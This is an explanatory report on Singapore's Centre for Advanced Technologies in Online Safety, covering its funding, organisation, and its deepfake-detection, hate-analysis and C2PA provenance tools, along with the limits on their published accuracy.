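# Singapore's Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)

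## What the centre is, who pays for it and how it is organised

The Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) is a research centre in Singapore that builds software to counter deepfakes, misinformation and hateful content online. The Singapore government funds it with S$50 million (about US$37 million) over five years. The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), the country's public research agency, hosts the centre and created it to run a national project called the Online Trust and Safety (OTS) Research Programme. Ministers and other agencies, not CATOS, enforce Singapore's online safety laws.

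In a typical case from December 2023, a deepfake video circulated on Facebook in which Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, appeared to promote an investment platform designed by Elon Musk. Thian described the case in *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)*, an article for the public-sector news site GovInsider. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of digital affairs, mentioned in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Online Trust and Safety Forum* (2024) that scammers had also used her face.

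The Lee video illustrates the problem but did not prompt the creation of CATOS, which was about nine months old when the video appeared. The problem is also wider than deepfakes. Teo cited a 2023 poll by the ministry in which about two-thirds of Singapore users said they had come across harmful content online. They most often named cyberbullying (29%) and sexual content (28%), neither of which depends on AI.

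### Deepfakes, detection, provenance and watermarks

A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Detection means judging from the content itself whether it was faked or altered, for instance by looking for odd lighting or speech that does not match the lips. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was edited. A watermark is a signal, often invisible, placed in the content that software can read later.

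Detection gives an estimate and works on files of unknown origin, without help from whoever made them. Provenance and watermarks require the maker's help, because someone has to attach the record or embed the signal before the file reaches the public.

CATOS works on both detection and provenance. Its director, Yang Yinping, told the Straits Times that even the best tools cannot consistently catch very realistic deepfakes (Koh, 2025, *Free tool to counter deepfake content to launch in 2026*). She therefore considers it necessary to check a file's source as well as examine the file itself.

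### Founding dates and budget

Published accounts disagree about when CATOS began because three events could count as its beginning. A*STAR set the centre up in March 2023, according to A*STAR Research's *Hidden hazards* (2025), a feature in the agency's magazine. The Ministry of Communications and Information, now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced it publicly on 10 January 2024. Teo officially launched it on 15 May 2024 at the first Online Trust and Safety Forum, before more than 250 people. Koh dates the centre to 2024, while a page on A*STAR's website gives 2023 as the launch year.

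Work began well before the ceremony. From April 2023 the centre held workshops and talks with local researchers, developers and companies, according to MDDI's *Online Trust and Safety Research Programme and Centre for Advanced Technologies* (2024). By January 2024 more than 30 people were involved, including scientists, engineers, operations staff and adjunct members. This headcount may include people who worked for the centre only part-time.

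The first S$20 million, announced in January 2024, was for the OTS Research Programme, which runs from 2023 to 2028. Four months later the National Research Foundation, a state body, added S$30 million, according to MDDI's *Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) to Receive S$50 Million* (2024). Both amounts fall under the digital economy part of the Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Plan, the government's plan for research spending.

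The programme and the centre share one budget of S$50 million, an average of S$10 million a year. A*STAR Research gives that figure for the programme, and the May 2024 release gives it for CATOS. Similarly, the ministry attributed the first S$20 million to the programme in January and to the centre in May. Neither announcement breaks the budget down by project, so the cost of a given tool can't be worked out from them.

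### What the additional S$30 million was for

MDDI listed three uses for the S$30 million. The first was new technology to detect content that is hateful, discriminatory or dangerous to people's health or safety, especially content that could damage relations between races and religions. The second was research on new threats, which CATOS would find through open calls (public invitations to submit research proposals for funding), hackathons and innovation challenges. The third was a sandbox, a closed environment for testing new tools.

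Survey data has since given some support to the decision to make race and religion a priority. In a 2024 MDDI survey that A*STAR Research cites, 42% of internet users in Singapore said they had encountered content inciting racial or religious tension, up from 13% a year earlier. Part of that increase may reflect events abroad or a change in how people answered.

As the ministry described it, the sandbox would work like this:

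1. A developer with a tool against some online harm enters a controlled virtual space that CATOS runs.
2. The developer tries the tool there on realistic scenarios, and can change it and try again quickly, without putting any live platform at risk.
3. If the tool proves effective, CATOS helps the developer to get it into use, through a licence or a service agreement.

In her speech, Teo said the sandbox would also let stakeholders try out new detection tools, which would make it useful to possible buyers as well as developers. Neither she nor the ministry explained who would decide whether a tool was effective, or by what measure. The choice of measure matters because a detector can score well on one collection of fakes and badly on another.

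Of the three items, the work on hate has the clearest public result, a trial function CATOS built to flag hateful text. For the open calls and the sandbox, there is little beyond plans. Neither A*STAR Research's long account of the centre from July 2025 nor the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reflecting on the Singapore Content Authenticity Summit 2026* (2026), which describes the centre's most recent large event in some detail, mentions a completed call, a winning proposal or a working sandbox. This is weak evidence, because a magazine feature or conference report may not mention a research call even if it has been completed. The conference report does credit a game from Nanyang Technological University to one of the centre's research divisions, so the programme seems to reach university teams by some route.

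The two funding announcements cover the period to 2028, when the programme ends. They contain no commitment for the years after that.

### Who steers, who hosts and who builds

MDDI sets the direction of the OTS Research Programme and oversees its progress, while the National Research Foundation administers it. A*STAR hosts the centre, and the senior staff CATOS presents publicly also hold A*STAR research posts. In the user guide to its provenance tool, CATOS calls the programme a funding initiative of the ministry and itself the programme's host. In practice, the centre and the programme are hard to tell apart. Yang leads both, as the centre's director and as the programme's lead principal investigator, the scientist responsible for the research.

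Yang's fields are affective computing (software that recognises emotion) and social media analysis, according to the *Speaker* page for the 2025 Singapore International Cyber Week. This may help explain why one of the centre's main products is a tool for measuring emotion in text, though the centre is best known for its work on deepfakes.

Under the director, CATOS divides its work into what it calls pillars. A*STAR Research lists them as deep tech research, systems engineering and programme coordination. Thian reported that Yang, speaking at the launch, described the last pillar as seamless user applications across the public and private sectors. The structure may have changed, or Yang may simply have been describing aims while A*STAR was describing departments.

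The important division is between research and engineering. Deep tech research produces engines, programs that each do one job, such as scoring a video for signs of manipulation. Systems engineering tests those engines and joins them into something an organisation can use. Therese Quieta, who came to A*STAR from commercial software, heads systems engineering, according to SICW's *Speaker* page on her. A*STAR's job advertisement *Research Scientist (Computational Social Science), IHPC* describes the goal as a single platform that scans websites and social media for fast-spreading false claims, deepfakes and hateful content, with a different mix of engines for each user. The advertisement describes a plan and does not prove that such a platform is running.

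CATOS also divides its projects into numbered work packages, of which there appear to be at least eight. SICW's *Deep Truth* (2025), the programme for a demonstration in October 2025, names the leaders of three:

- Soumik Mondal leads work package 4, which covers the deepfake detector and the automatic fact-checker.
- Wang Yunlong leads work package 5, which reviews and evaluates emerging technology.
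- Quieta leads work package 8, integrated engineering.

Mondal works at A*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research, and Wang and Quieta work at its Institute of High Performance Computing. Joey Tianyi Zhou, deputy director of A*STAR's Centre for Frontier AI Research, is also a principal scientist at CATOS under a joint appointment, according to the biographies in *Evolving from Single-modal to Multi-modal Facial Deepfake Detection* (2024), a paper he co-wrote. CATOS is thus more a joint effort by existing A*STAR groups on one problem than a separate institute.

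At the launch, Ben Chua of Cyber Youth Singapore, a civil society group, complained that the country had plenty of online safety efforts, but they faded as quickly as they started because nobody consolidated them, Thian reported.

Singapore also has an older centre with a similar purpose, the Digital Trust Centre, which the government launched in 2022. Teo said in her speech that the Digital Trust Centre works on digital identity, trusted ways to share and compute on data, and algorithms that evaluate whether a system is trustworthy, while CATOS deals with what people see, hear and read online. A program that detects cloned voices, for example, would belong to CATOS.

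### Three themes and their tools

The OTS Research Programme groups its research into themes by whether a tool acts on content when someone makes it, while it spreads, or once it reaches an audience. A*STAR Research lists the main platform or platforms under each theme.

| Theme | Where it acts | Aim | Main platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Creation of content, by government, news media and websites | Establish reliable sources and protect the integrity of what they publish | Provo, which attaches provenance records to files |
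| Early detection | Spread of content, through platforms, influencers and advertising | Stop harmful content before it travels far | Sleuth, which checks for deepfakes and false claims; CrystalFeel Plus, which analyses emotion and hate in text |
| Mitigation and empowerment | Reception of content, by the public and community leaders | Encourage people to share responsibly and judge what they see | OTS Educational Hub |

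The list has some gaps compared with the plans of January 2024. MDDI said then that watermarking was among the technologies CATOS would test, but none of the main platforms is a watermarking tool. The image watermarking shown at the centre's forum in May 2026 came from an outside company, Imatag, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. The ministry also wanted CATOS to identify what makes a society vulnerable to harmful content and to develop remedies, such as flagging or correcting misinformation. The main platform for the theme closest to that aim is an education hub, and the software is under the other two themes.

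None of the listed platforms deals mainly with cyberbullying or sexual content, the harms that users reported most often in the 2023 poll. CrystalFeel Plus might catch some abusive messages, but its developers have focused on hostility towards racial and religious groups.

### Partners and public education

The companies and volunteers that work with CATOS mostly contribute expertise or a place to try things out. The software company Adobe signed an agreement with the centre in 2024 to explore provenance technology in Singapore. CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks dubious messages people send it over WhatsApp, agreed to explore the centre's fact-checking tools. Mediacorp, the national broadcaster, has supplied a newsroom. Willy Tan, its head of AI strategy, and Quieta led a session at the 2026 forum on attaching provenance records to news content, which drew on Mediacorp's experience,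 according to the Content Authenticity Initiative.

The centre also has an audience in other public agencies. At the October 2025 demonstration, an engineer from the Cyber Security Agency spoke about AI-enabled threats, and CATOS staff then showed the first version of their combined toolkit in a session aimed at policymakers.

The centre has links with universities in Singapore and abroad. At the 2026 forum, Nanyang Technological University showed a fact-checking game and the Singapore Institute of Technology showed a game about critical thinking. Ian McLoughlin, a professor at the institute, and Cheryl Lim of CATOS led a discussion of how language and culture affect the way people read labels on content. Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California thanks a CATOS team called Resonance and collaborators at A*STAR for the data used in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding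 Morals* (2026), a study of online hate in Singapore. An American grant supported the study, so the centre contributed data rather than money. Outside analysis of such data is useful to the centre, which otherwise describes its own results.

Residents are most likely to encounter the programme through public education. The OTS Educational Hub supports other organisations that teach the public, and the best-documented example is a community roadshow with the National Library Board. The board runs the SURE programme ("Source, Understand, Research, Evaluate"), which teaches people to check information before they trust it. A*STAR Research reported that the roadshow covers AI literacy and deepfakes, but it did not report attendance figures or any test of whether visitors became better at spotting fakes.

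### Six technologies, four of them adopted

According to A*STAR's undated web page *AI for Online Trust and Safety (OTS)*, CATOS has developed six new technologies since 2023, and organisations have adopted four of them. A*STAR names four of those organisations: GovTech, which builds digital services for the government; Mediacorp; the Defence Science and Technology Agency; and the Public Transport Council, a statutory board under the transport ministry.

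A*STAR does not say which of the four named organisations adopted which of the four technologies, and several may use the same one. It introduces the names with the word "including", so there may be other adopters. It also does not say whether adoption means a trial, a paid licence or daily use.

Thian reported that the Public Transport Council has used a social monitoring platform from A*STAR to track intense emotions and possible falsehoods that are likely to go viral. That partnership is older than CATOS. If it is the one in the count, at least part of the centre's record began as earlier A*STAR work, which would be unsurprising given how the centre was formed. Thian does not name the platform. It sounds much like the original CrystalFeel, an emotion analysis engine that A*STAR already licenses to public agencies, but that is a guess.

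Mediacorp's newsroom work concerned provenance, but the published accounts of it do not establish that the broadcaster adopted Provo. Staff at some public agencies and media companies use Sleuth, according to Marketing-Interactive's *SG develops new tool to verify digital content and tackle deepfakes*, which relays a Straits Times report and does not name the organisations. GovTech and the defence agency might be among them, or might have adopted something else.

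## How the centre's tools detect deepfakes, false claims and hateful content

Sleuth, one of the centre's main platforms, checks video, audio, images and text for signs of manipulation and compares factual claims with online sources. It began at A*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research. The institute's undated product page, *The Sleuth*, presents it mainly as a way to help newsrooms decide which footage from the public to broadcast, now that amateurs can make convincing fakes with AI video generators.

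### How Sleuth checks a clip

Sleuth has separate engines for video, audio and lip-sync. This is useful because a forger may alter only part of a clip, for example by laying a cloned voice over real footage or by swapping a face and keeping the original sound.

CATOS has not published a full account of how the engines work together. From what A*STAR has disclosed, a clip of a minister recommending an investment would go through roughly these steps:

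1. An editor submits the clip to Sleuth, which A*STAR offers as an online service.
2. The video engine analyses the picture. Typical cues are odd facial movements, lighting that does not fit the scene and missing physiological signals, such as the faint change in skin colour that comes with each heartbeat.
3. The audio engine analyses the voice for traces of synthesis or editing.
4. The lip-sync engine compares the movements of the mouth with the sounds.
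5. Sleuth highlights the segment that appears altered, even if the rest of the clip is genuine.

Mondal, whose team developed Sleuth, listed these visual cues for A*STAR Research as ones that detection software in general examines, so Sleuth may not use all of them. Marketing-Interactive, citing The Straits Times, reported that Sleuth analyses pixel-level anomalies and covers a scene's surroundings as well as faces.

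Highlighting a segment matters because a forger can reverse the meaning of a speech by changing a few seconds of it, and a single score averaged over the whole clip could hide the change. Detectors often avoid this by scoring short segments separately. A*STAR has not disclosed whether Sleuth does so, or how it combines the results of the three engines. dblp's list of Soumik Mondal's publications up to November 2025 includes no paper on Sleuth's design.

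A*STAR also lists a feature that compares a video, image or text with the original online. Where an original exists, the comparison is stronger evidence than a score, because the editor can see what someone changed. The feature can't help with a fully generated clip, which has no original.

Yang told the Straits Times that unnatural blinking and blurring around the mouth might once have revealed a deepfake but no longer do so reliably, Koh reported. Software can measure irregularities too small for people to see, but future deepfake generators may eliminate those too.

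### How the fact-checker works, and the plan for CheckMate

A deepfake detector should find nothing wrong with a genuine video posted with a false claim, such as footage of a flood abroad described as showing Singapore. Sleuth therefore includes automated fact-checking, in which software picks out a claim, retrieves evidence and checks whether the evidence supports it.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) sets out the usual stages. Take a forwarded message that reads "Share this now! Train fares will double on Monday":

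1. The software picks out the part worth checking, which is the claim about fares.
2. It searches for evidence, such as recent announcements by the Public Transport Council.
3. It compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough evidence.
4. If the system can explain itself, it also gives a justification for the verdict.

Mondal told A*STAR Research that Sleuth's fact-checker handles several types of media and checks claims against reliable online sources. A*STAR describes a messaging version in which a user would send a text and get a reply within seconds, with supporting details. It would also check the text for scams and hateful speech.

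The verdict depends heavily on what evidence is retrieved, because this kind of software is built to treat that evidence as true. A*STAR has not listed the sources that Sleuth counts as reliable. The choice of sources would matter most for claims about the government, which funds the tool and publishes much of the likely evidence. New rumours are also difficult to check, since there may be no evidence to retrieve yet. The right answer is then "not enough evidence", but A*STAR's description mentions only true and false.

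If one tool combines a deepfake detector and a fact-checker, a "no manipulation found" result could make a false caption, such as the one in the flood example, seem more credible. Showing the two results separately can reduce this risk. Sagar, a researcher at the University of Western Australia, has studied whether detectors that look for altered pixels help to verify a claim made by an image and its caption together, or mislead the fact-checker about the claim's authenticity.

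CATOS planned to share its fact-checking technology with CheckMate, the volunteer service. Thian reported that public sector employees started CheckMate as volunteers for better.sg, a civic technology group. CheckMate's WhatsApp bot accepts text, images and videos (Abdullah, 2024, *New centre to help S'pore fight online harms gets 50m funding*). Software that retrieved evidence and drafted a verdict could let the volunteers handle more messages. Reports from the launch describe the partnership as a plan, and it is unclear whether CheckMate now runs on CATOS software.

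### What the 90% accuracy figure means

A*STAR reports that its technology for detecting manipulated faces reached a "minimum accuracy of 90% on a blind dataset", which presumably means clips the developers had not seen beforehand. It claims "state-of-the-art" accuracy for its other engines but gives no numbers.

A*STAR does not name the dataset or the generators that made the fakes, or give the dataset's size, the proportion of fakes or the test date. The date alone could make the figure less useful, since a detector that did well on face swaps from a few years ago may do badly on current ones.

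An accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error, missing a fake and flagging a genuine clip (a false positive). When fakes are rare, false positives can outnumber the fakes a tool catches. For example, if 100 of 10,000 clips are fake and a tool is right 90% of the time on both fake and genuine clips, it flags 90 fakes and 990 genuine clips, so only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged clips are fake.

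The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The tool catches 90% of fakes throughout.

| Share of all clips that are fake | Share of flagged clips that are fake, if the tool wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips | The same, if it wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

These numbers are invented, not measurements of Sleuth, but they suggest where such a tool is most useful. The situation of an editor who checks only clips that already look suspicious is probably closer to the bottom row. The platform CATOS has planned, which would scan websites and social media, would probably operate in conditions closer to the top row or above it. Most of the alarms from a detector with 90% accuracy would then be false, and people would have to check each one.

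### How detectors cope with real deepfakes

Detectors usually do worse on fakes from social media than on fakes made in a laboratory. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested a range of detectors on 232 images and 173 videos, some fake and some genuine, from a database of political deepfake incidents. They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, where guessing would give 50%. The best academic or government detector reached about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Paid tools generally did better but also struggled, especially with video.

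Compression is part of the explanation, because social media platforms shrink and re-encode uploads, which removes fine detail and adds distortions. About 87% of the images in the test had a fairly low resolution of 720p or 480p. Tools that analyse pixels, such as Sleuth, could have the same difficulty, particularly on WhatsApp, which also compresses video.

The comparison with Sleuth is loose because most of the material came from American politics and the academic and government detectors had accessible source code. A*STAR offers Sleuth as a hosted service and may update it more often, as the sellers of paid tools do.

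Language also causes problems for audio detectors. Mondal co-wrote a study of this problem. For *SEA-Spoof*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected real speech in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, then used ten open-source and four commercial speech generators to produce fakes from the same transcripts. They reported results as an equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. A rate of 50% is no better than chance.

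Their strongest detector, MoLEx, gave these results before and after the team retrained it on the new collection:

| Test material | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof5, a standard test, mainly in English | 1.25% | 5.6% |
| The whole SEA-Spoof collection | 43.8% | 0.2% |
| Fakes from commercial generators only | 61.4% | 0.28% |
| Commercial fakes in Malay | 58.7% | 1.35% |

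Before retraining, MoLEx did worse than chance on the commercial fakes, which means it tended to rate them as more genuine than real people's speech. Retraining greatly improved its performance, but the test fakes came from the same 14 generators as the training fakes, so the 0.2% result is weak evidence of how MoLEx would handle a new generator. Retraining also more than quadrupled its errors on the standard test. The team thought that mixing old and new training data could prevent this.

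The evidence for a general collapse on Asian languages is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest. The two other detectors they tried already had error rates of about 35% on the standard test, and one of them did no worse on the Asian material. The recordings also came from different sources, so language was not the only thing that changed. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) provides better evidence that language itself matters. Detectors were trained on some of the six languages and tested on the rest. For all six speech models in the study, errors rose as the tested language became more distant from the training languages.

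*Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) notes that SEA-Spoof also lacks a newer type of fake, speech from neural audio codecs, which compress a voice into compact codes and rebuild it from them. New speech generators repeatedly cause problems for detectors because fakes in circulation become less like the training examples, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AUDETER*. Sleuth's audio engine may or may not draw on the SEA-Spoof work, so these scores cannot replace a test of Sleuth itself.

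Other teams in Singapore are working on the same weakness. The OTS Research Programme part-funded *Open-Set Deepfake Detection* (2024), a Nanyang Technological University study on detecting kinds of deepfake not in the training data.

Singapore Management University (SMU) has a project with South Korea called DeepShield, with work due to start in January 2026. According to SMU, the team aimed to gather about 200,000 annotated video clips from public collections such as YouTube8M and make the deepfake versions itself. It would then know exactly what was different in each fake, which helps in training software to locate alterations. But these fakes may not resemble those in circulation. Lin and colleagues found clear differences between laboratory fakes and political deepfakes from social media, so DeepShield would also need testing on real cases.

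### The accuracy question in Parliament

In August 2024, He Ting Ru, an opposition member of Parliament, asked how accurate the government's deepfake detectors were, how it would tell harmful deepfakes from satire, and what would happen if it wrongly identified a video as a deepfake. MDDI (2024) replied in writing that the government had several tools, including some from commercial suppliers and some developed with researchers such as those at CATOS. It declined to publish the tools' accuracy because it constantly updates them and because malicious actors could exploit the information.

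The ministry addressed satire and mistakes by referring to the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), under which ministers can order corrections or the removal of false statements. It said satire does not meet the criteria for action unless it contains falsehoods that harm the public interest. Anyone who disagrees with an order can appeal in court.

The law requires a falsehood that is against the public interest before an order can be made, so a detector's score alone should not be enough. But a false positive can do harm without an order. If a newsroom drops a genuine video because Sleuth flagged it, for example, there is no order to appeal against.

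Secrecy is easiest to justify for details such as which generators a detector misses, since a forger could choose one of those. A dated, overall false positive rate would reveal much less, and A*STAR has already published one accuracy figure for Sleuth. In Britain, by contrast, Home Office minister Phillips (2026) told Parliament that a new framework for evaluating detectors would cover false positives and false negatives and produce comparable figures for buyers. This commits the government to measuring these error rates, though not necessarily to publishing them.

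In May 2026, Sylvia Lim, another opposition member, asked what accuracy benchmarks INDEPTH, a detector for government agencies, would have to meet before public use. MDDI (2026) replied that INDEPTH was not intended for the public and again declined to reveal its capabilities.

### Why the public can't use Sleuth yet

In November 2025 Sleuth was open only to staff at some public agencies and media companies. According to Marketing-Interactive, Mondal told the Straits Times that the team was still assessing whether to offer it more widely, and mentioned accuracy thresholds and infrastructure demands. Both are plausible obstacles, because analysing video for many users takes a lot of computing power and most people have no forensic training to interpret a doubtful score. Lin and colleagues found that carefully adjusting a detector's threshold can improve results but takes more expertise than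 the average user has.

A*STAR lists WhatsApp and Telegram versions and a browser plug-in as in development, but CATOS does not appear to have opened any of them to the general public. The government's ScamShield app lets people report and check suspicious messages and links, but the ministry said in May 2026 that it had no plans to add real-time risk scores for suspicious media.

### CrystalFeel Plus and the detection of hate

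The main engine of CrystalFeel Plus identifies emotions in text and scores their intensity, whether or not the text makes a factual claim. A furious post should score higher for anger than a mildly irritated one, so an agency can find the most emotional posts among thousands on the same subject.

The developers added a lexicon of emotional expressions in Singlish, Singapore's mix of English and local languages. A local reader would recognise exasperation in a phrase such as "buay tahan" ("can't stand it"), but software built for standard English might miss it. Raj Kumar Gupta, one of the developers, told A*STAR Research that the lexicon helps the engine work on both standard and colloquial English.

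Hate detection is a separate function that was still in beta in July 2025. The developers justify their focus on racial and religious groups by citing the ministry's 2024 survey, which showed a steep rise in users encountering content that incites tension between these groups.

An emotion score alone can't identify hateful content, because a calm sentence can demean a religion and an angry one may come from someone describing racist abuse they have suffered. Wang Yunlong, who also works on the tool, acknowledged that toxicity is subjective and that people from different cultures can read the same content differently. Sarcasm is also difficult, and the team plans to add an engine for it, called Crystalace, and another for emotional expressions in video.

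A*STAR Research reports that scientists have validated the original CrystalFeel for describing emotions online during the COVID-19 pandemic and for predicting which news would go viral and who might need mental health support. This validation did not cover whether CrystalFeel Plus can recognise hate, and A*STAR Research gives no error rates for the beta function.

Officials could also use software that ranks posts by anger to follow criticism of their own policies. The Public Transport Council's monitoring of emotions online shows how close the two uses can be, since complaints about fares are an ordinary part of politics. Critics have made a related complaint about Singapore's misinformation laws, saying they chill free speech and serve to silence opponents. At the launch of CATOS, Teo called such arguments distorted and said governments could do little about them except build trust by involving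 the public, but she was discussing legislation, not the tracking of emotions. Yang told A*STAR Research more generally that people must be careful how they use these technologies as they approach practical application, but did not say which agencies should be allowed to monitor public feeling or what they could do with the results.

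## How Provo records where an image or video came from

Provo is a web application from CATOS that lets a publisher attach a signed record of origin to an image or video. Unlike Sleuth, it does not look for signs of forgery. The record follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. C2PA calls these records Content Credentials. Provo's usefulness to readers therefore depends largely on the standard and on how widely publishers and platforms support it.

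### How the standard works on a news photograph

Suppose a Singapore newsroom publishes a photograph of a flooded road. Under version 2.3 of the standard, set out in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the process runs roughly like this:

1. The newsroom's software computes a hash of the finished file, a long number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the data.
2. The software collects statements about the picture, such as who published it, when, and what edits they made.
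3. It puts the hash of the file and hashes of the statements into a "claim", and signs the claim with the newsroom's secret key. A certificate from an outside authority links that key to the newsroom's name.
4. It packs the statements, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the file.
5. A reader's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature, and checks the certificate against a list of trusted signers.

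The hash leaves out the manifest itself, as the explainer site ImgKey points out, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the number.

C2PA (2025) uses established technology where possible, including X.509 certificates, the type that secure websites use. Certificates expire, but a trusted time-stamp lets software check years later whether the newsroom signed while its certificate was valid.

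The cryptography shows that the holder of a certain key signed the file, but not that the holder is trustworthy. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, and a separate trust list determines which signers count as trusted. There is more than one such list. IPTC maintains one for news publishers whose identity it has verified, and Christian Paquin used it in an experimental browser extension that could confirm a video came from the BBC. A small newsroom could sign its photograph correctly and still appear as an unknown signer because it isn't on the list the reader's software uses.

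### What happens when someone changes the picture

C2PA recommends making a new manifest at significant moments, such as when an editor exports a finished picture from an editing program, so the newsroom does not need one for every adjustment. The new manifest is added to the earlier one, forming what A*STAR Research describes as a chain of signatures showing who made edits, when and where.

| What happens to the flood photograph | What a reader's software finds |
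|---|---|
| The newsroom crops it in software that supports C2PA, and signs the result | A valid manifest that records the crop |
| The newsroom crops it in software that does not support C2PA | A failed check, or no manifest |
| A stranger makes the water look deeper, in software that leaves the old manifest in place | A failed check, because the hash no longer matches |
| A stranger alters it, removes the manifest and signs the result with another certificate | A signature in another name, which may not be on the trust list |
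| A platform strips the metadata, or someone takes a screenshot | No manifest |

A failed check shows that the file has changed since the newsroom signed it, but not whether the change was malicious, because a harmless crop can also make the check fail.

A stranger can also use the system to discredit a genuine picture. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call this a reversal attack. For example, someone could make a trivial change to the flood photograph with an AI tool that records its own use. The new manifest would correctly record that AI had modified the picture, and readers might conclude there was no flood. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where a picture was edited, so readers can see whether the changes matter.

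### Two press claims about Provo's labels

Marketing-Interactive, citing the Straits Times, reported that Provo's labels disappear automatically if someone manipulates the image without authorisation, and that the content remains traceable when people repost it. Both claims go beyond what the standard provides.

A manifest stays in the file unless software removes it. If the stranger's software leaves it there, the check fails. Provo's extension might then hide the label, so the reader would see it disappear. This would avoid alarming people over a harmless crop, but it would also make a tampered picture look the same as one that nobody ever signed.

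The second claim holds only where a platform keeps the manifest and leaves the file intact. Uploading, downloading, resizing, converting to another format and taking a screenshot can all remove or break the metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Adobe names LinkedIn and its own portfolio site Behance as platforms that display credentials. Young and colleagues report that from January 2027 California will require large platforms to retain provenance data where technically feasible. Users in Singapore would benefit if the platforms made this change everywhere, but the platforms may limit it to California.

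### How a watermark can recover a lost record

A watermark can reconnect a picture with its manifest. Before publication, the newsroom hides a short identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest in a database. If a platform later strips the metadata, a checking tool reads the identifier and uses it to fetch the stored copy.

A fingerprint does the same job without changing the picture. The tool computes a short code from the picture's general appearance and searches the database for a close match. C2PA calls both methods "soft bindings" because they tolerate moderate changes that would stop the exact hash from matching, as ImgKey explains.

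Young and colleagues think a securely signed manifest, recovered through an invisible watermark, is a promising way to confirm a file's history with high confidence. They advise against relying on fingerprints for this, because different pictures can produce matching codes and people would have to review the matches. Storing what reviewers need, such as small copies of the pictures, is also expensive at scale.

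The Microsoft report cites research in which attackers removed watermarks almost completely with little damage to the image, so watermarks help more against a careless platform than against a skilled forger. A watermark that survives resizing might also survive a small malicious edit. The recovered manifest would then show where the picture came from, but the reader would still have to compare the picture with the original to find the edit.

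Some existing systems can recover a label after a platform strips a file's metadata. Adobe can store credentials in its cloud as well as in the file, and its inspection tool accepts a screenshot. Imatag demonstrated watermark recovery at the CATOS forum in May 2026. But CATOS mentions neither a watermark nor a database of manifests in its Provo guide, so there is no known way for a Provo label to survive a platform that strips metadata.

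### What Provo adds for publishers and readers

CATOS designed Provo in the belief that technical difficulty, more than lack of interest, was keeping publishers from using C2PA. According to CATOS's undated user guide, a publisher logs in, selects a JPEG, PNG or SVG image or an MP4 video, and clicks a button to upload and sign it. Provo then supplies HTML code to paste into a page on the website builders WordPress or Wix. On Webflow, another website builder, a publisher can connect an account so that signed images appear in its media library, and visitors to the published page see a small "Cr" logo.

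Uploading files one at a time would suit a small publisher better than a newsroom that handles hundreds of pictures a day. Quieta told A*STAR Research that Provo can also fit into existing publishing workflows, which a large newsroom would probably need.

Marketing-Interactive reported that Provo's labels would show the original publisher, the posting date and the edits made before publication, but the guide has no step for entering edits. Provo may carry them over from earlier manifests, if the camera and editing software created any. Otherwise, the record would begin when the publisher uploads the finished picture, and readers would have to trust the publisher about what happened before then.

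Koh reported that readers would inspect the labels with a free browser extension. This should work for pictures on news sites, but a browser extension normally can't inspect content in a phone app such as WhatsApp, where many dubious messages circulate.

A scammer who could open a Provo account in a newspaper's name could sign a fake to make it look official. According to Marketing-Interactive, Quieta told the Straits Times that her team was working on identity checks and considering a link to Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity.

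GovTech's *Sign with Singpass* already provides part of what such a link would need. It lets people sign documents through the Singpass app, using certificates from the National Certification Authority. GovTech does not mention Provo, and CATOS has not announced a decision. Singpass would also establish only who a person is, so a newsroom would still have to show that this person may sign on its behalf.

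CATOS has not made clear whose certificate Provo uses. If every file carries the centre's own signature, a reader who sees a newspaper's name is relying on CATOS to have checked the account properly. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* specifies how a named person or organisation can add a second signature to the one from the software, so the newspaper could vouch for the photograph directly.

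### From the Adobe agreement to the 2026 summit

Provo grew out of a plan that dates from the centre's public launch. When CATOS signed its agreement with Adobe in May 2024, MDDI described it as part of the centre's work on plug-ins and other software for adding provenance information to articles and images. Thian reported that CATOS wanted to offer such plug-ins to end users too.

By July 2025 Quieta's team had a first version of Provo, aimed at news publications. That October Quieta demonstrated C2PA technology at Singapore International Cyber Week, according to SICW. On 24 November the Straits Times reported that Provo would launch in 2026 as a free tool, and Quieta said to expect details of the public release in May.

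CATOS then organised the Singapore Content Authenticity Summit on 12 May 2026, with support from C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative. Nearly 200 people attended. CATOS showed Provo at a booth, and Canon presented cameras nearby that attach credentials when someone takes a picture. In its account of the day, the Initiative described Provo as a tool for verification in newsrooms, a narrower purpose than in November, when it was announced as a free tool for the public. Neither that account nor IPTC's includes a release date.

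The Mediacorp case study that Tan and Quieta presented was the closest thing at the summit to evidence from daily use. The published accounts do not report how many items Mediacorp signed, how long signing took, whether the credentials survived on social media or whether any reader looked at them. Provo was probably involved, because Quieta took part in the session, but the accounts describe the case study as an example of the C2PA standard and do not name the software.

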